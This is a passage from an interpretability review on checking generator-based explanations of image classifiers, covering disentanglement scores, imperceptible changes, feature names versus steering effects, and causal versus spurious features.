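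To compute the score, Wu and colleagues kept the 31 of their 40 labelled attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal, and for each one used only the clearest 2% of examples at either end. They then trained models to predict each attribute from the style channels. In the standard version of this score, channel i receives

D_i = 1 + Σ_k P_ik log_K P_ik

where K is the number of attributes and P_ik is the share of the channel's predictive value that goes to attribute k. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more predictive channels.

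With 31 attributes, a channel split evenly between two of them scores 0.80 instead of 1, and one split evenly among three scores 0.68. An average of 0.75 could therefore mean that a typical channel is tied to two or three attributes, and it doesn't mean that 75% of edits change only one attribute.

The score also involves no editing. It measures which channels go together with which attributes in randomly generated faces, and it misses any attribute that none of the classifiers labels. It also depends on the images used. In a second comparison, with somewhat less natural images and 25 attributes, StyleSpace scored only 0.63, against 0.54 for a variant of W space. Wu and colleagues' other measure, attribute dependency, is closer to what an experimenter needs because it measures how much an edit aimed at one attribute changes the others. Their StyleSpace edits also did better on this measure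 than edits in the older spaces.

Suppose an edit removes a person's glasses and also lightens the skin around the eyes, and the logit falls by 3. That drop measures only the combined effect of the two changes. To separate their effects, the experimenter needs another edit that lightens the skin but leaves the glasses in place.

### Changes that people don't notice

An edit may also work through details that nobody sees. People can change a classifier's answer by altering a picture's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, a well-known result called an adversarial example. This is possible because many tiny effects add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the logit's gradient with respect to each number has an average size of 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then moving every number by 1/255 in the unfavourable direction lowers the logit by about

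150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A generator edit should be much less efficient at moving the logit because it isn't built pixel by pixel to do so. But the search does select for this effect to some extent. Detect screens channels by the classifier's gradient, and StylEx trains its generator with the classifier. A channel that raises the eyebrows and adds a faint texture would rank highly even if the texture alone moved the logit, and people would then wrongly attribute the change to the eyebrows. It is unclear how often this happens.

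Researchers can partly check in three ways whether an edit raised the eyebrows and changed nothing else. Detect's difference mask marks the changed pixels, so it reveals a change in an unexpected place, but not a texture hidden inside the eyebrows. DiDAE's re-encoding shows that the intended component moved, but not whether the others stayed still. Human viewers can confirm that the eyebrows rose, but can't rule out changes they don't see.

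An experimenter could also use the difference mask to copy only the eyebrows from the edited picture into the original, then classify the result. If the logit falls by as much as before, changes elsewhere in the picture aren't needed to explain the drop. Lightly blurring both the original and edited pictures and measuring again would test whether the drop depends on fine textures, which blurring often removes. Both checks take little work for the few dozen channels that remain at the end of a search.

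### What a name describes

Experimenters name features in two ways, neither of which shows how a feature affects the classifier's answer. For a direction inside a classifier, they usually look at the pictures that activate it most, so the name describes what the feature responds to. For a generator channel, they compare pictures before and after an edit, so the name describes how the channel changes the picture.

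Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that a name based on when a feature is active can differ greatly from the feature's actual effect. One sparse-autoencoder feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered the model along this feature's direction and asked it questions such as whether it is sentient, collecting 96 answers at each steering strength.

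| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label. Strengthening it also reduced them, although if the label were correct, there should have been more, or at least no fewer. At +500, the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation. Someone who tested only negative strengths would have concluded that the label was correct.

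Strong steering also damages the text, which complicates the result. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repetitive phrasing, compared with 89 without steering. This case did not qualify as a clean switch under the researchers' preregistered rule. A feature with a similar label in another model, Gemma-2-2B, gave much cleaner text. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The fall in disclaimers was expected from the label but the new voice was not, so this example contradicts the label less strongly.

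It is hard to know how common such failures are. Of the three Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined closely, one switched voice, one behaved as its label suggested, and one only broke the text. They found no more clear cases in a screen of the top 50 features, but by the time a perturbation was strong enough to change the style, it had usually ruined the text. Other research they review also finds that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. For example, Arad and colleagues found that the features whose labels best fit their inputs are rarely the ones with the clearest effect on the output.

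The same gap could easily occur in an image classifier. A direction named "landing gear" because of the pictures that activate it most might lower the logit of the aircraft class it is most active on, or raise that logit when pushed a little and lower it when pushed further. Pushing the direction both ways at several strengths would reveal this with only a few more runs.

A name based on an edit describes the most visible change, which may not be the one that moved the classifier. Nearly everyone who saw StylEx's edits could describe them consistently, but that doesn't show they had named the cause. Vision-language models are faster but have the same problem. Detect's model, for example, only judges whether the glasses changed. People are also an imperfect standard for checking its answers. Chen and colleagues discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks, and because individuals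 were inconsistent, they compared the models with the majority answer as well as with individuals.

A channel's name becomes more credible when a new test gives the result the name would lead us to expect. If a channel affects a glasses classifier because it changes the eyebrows, changing the eyebrows with another tool should have a similar effect. ZOOM's result on bushy eyebrows is evidence of this kind.

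### Causes of the answer and causes of the label

Perturbing a picture shows what causes the classifier's answer, but not what causes the condition it is meant to recognise. A classifier trained to predict a label will use anything in the picture that is correlated with the label, whatever the reason.

| How the feature and the label are connected | Example | Adding the feature to the picture | Adding the feature in the world |
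|---|---|---|---|
| The feature causes the label | Ice on a road, and cars skidding | Raises the score | More cars skid |
| The label causes the feature | An eye disease, and deposits on the retina | Raises the score | Doesn't cause the disease |
| Something else causes both | Eyeliner and low haemoglobin, both linked to sex | Raises the score | Doesn't lower haemoglobin |

The change in confidence can be identical in all three rows. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about roads, eyes or blood, such as an experiment or a study that accounts for other differences between people. This is why Lang and colleagues present their medical findings as hypotheses. A feature may also be a real cause without affecting the classifier's confidence, because it isn't visible or because another feature predicts the label just as well.

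In many image tasks, the question is whether a feature is relevant to the correct label, rather than whether it causes the label. Glasses don't cause the label "wearing glasses", because the label records that they are there. A change in confidence can't show whether a feature is relevant or spurious either, because that depends on the correct label, which is not one of the classifier's outputs.

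Suppose raising the eyebrows lowers a classifier's logit by 2 on every face. This feature is spurious if the task is to detect glasses, but relevant if the task is to detect a calm expression. The network, the pictures and the measured effects could be the same in both cases, so no calculation based on those effects alone can correctly label the feature as spurious or relevant in both.

Someone therefore has to decide what the label means, which isn't always obvious. Bau and colleagues' scene classifier used a snow channel to recognise ski resorts. A ski resort without snow is still a ski resort, so snow would be spurious by Chen and colleagues' definition. But snow is good evidence of a ski resort in winter photographs, and a classifier that ignored it would probably do worse on them. If the same classifier had to find resorts in summer satellite images, relying on snow would be a serious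 fault. A vision-language model or a panel of experts can decide what the label means, but either must be told what the classifier is for.
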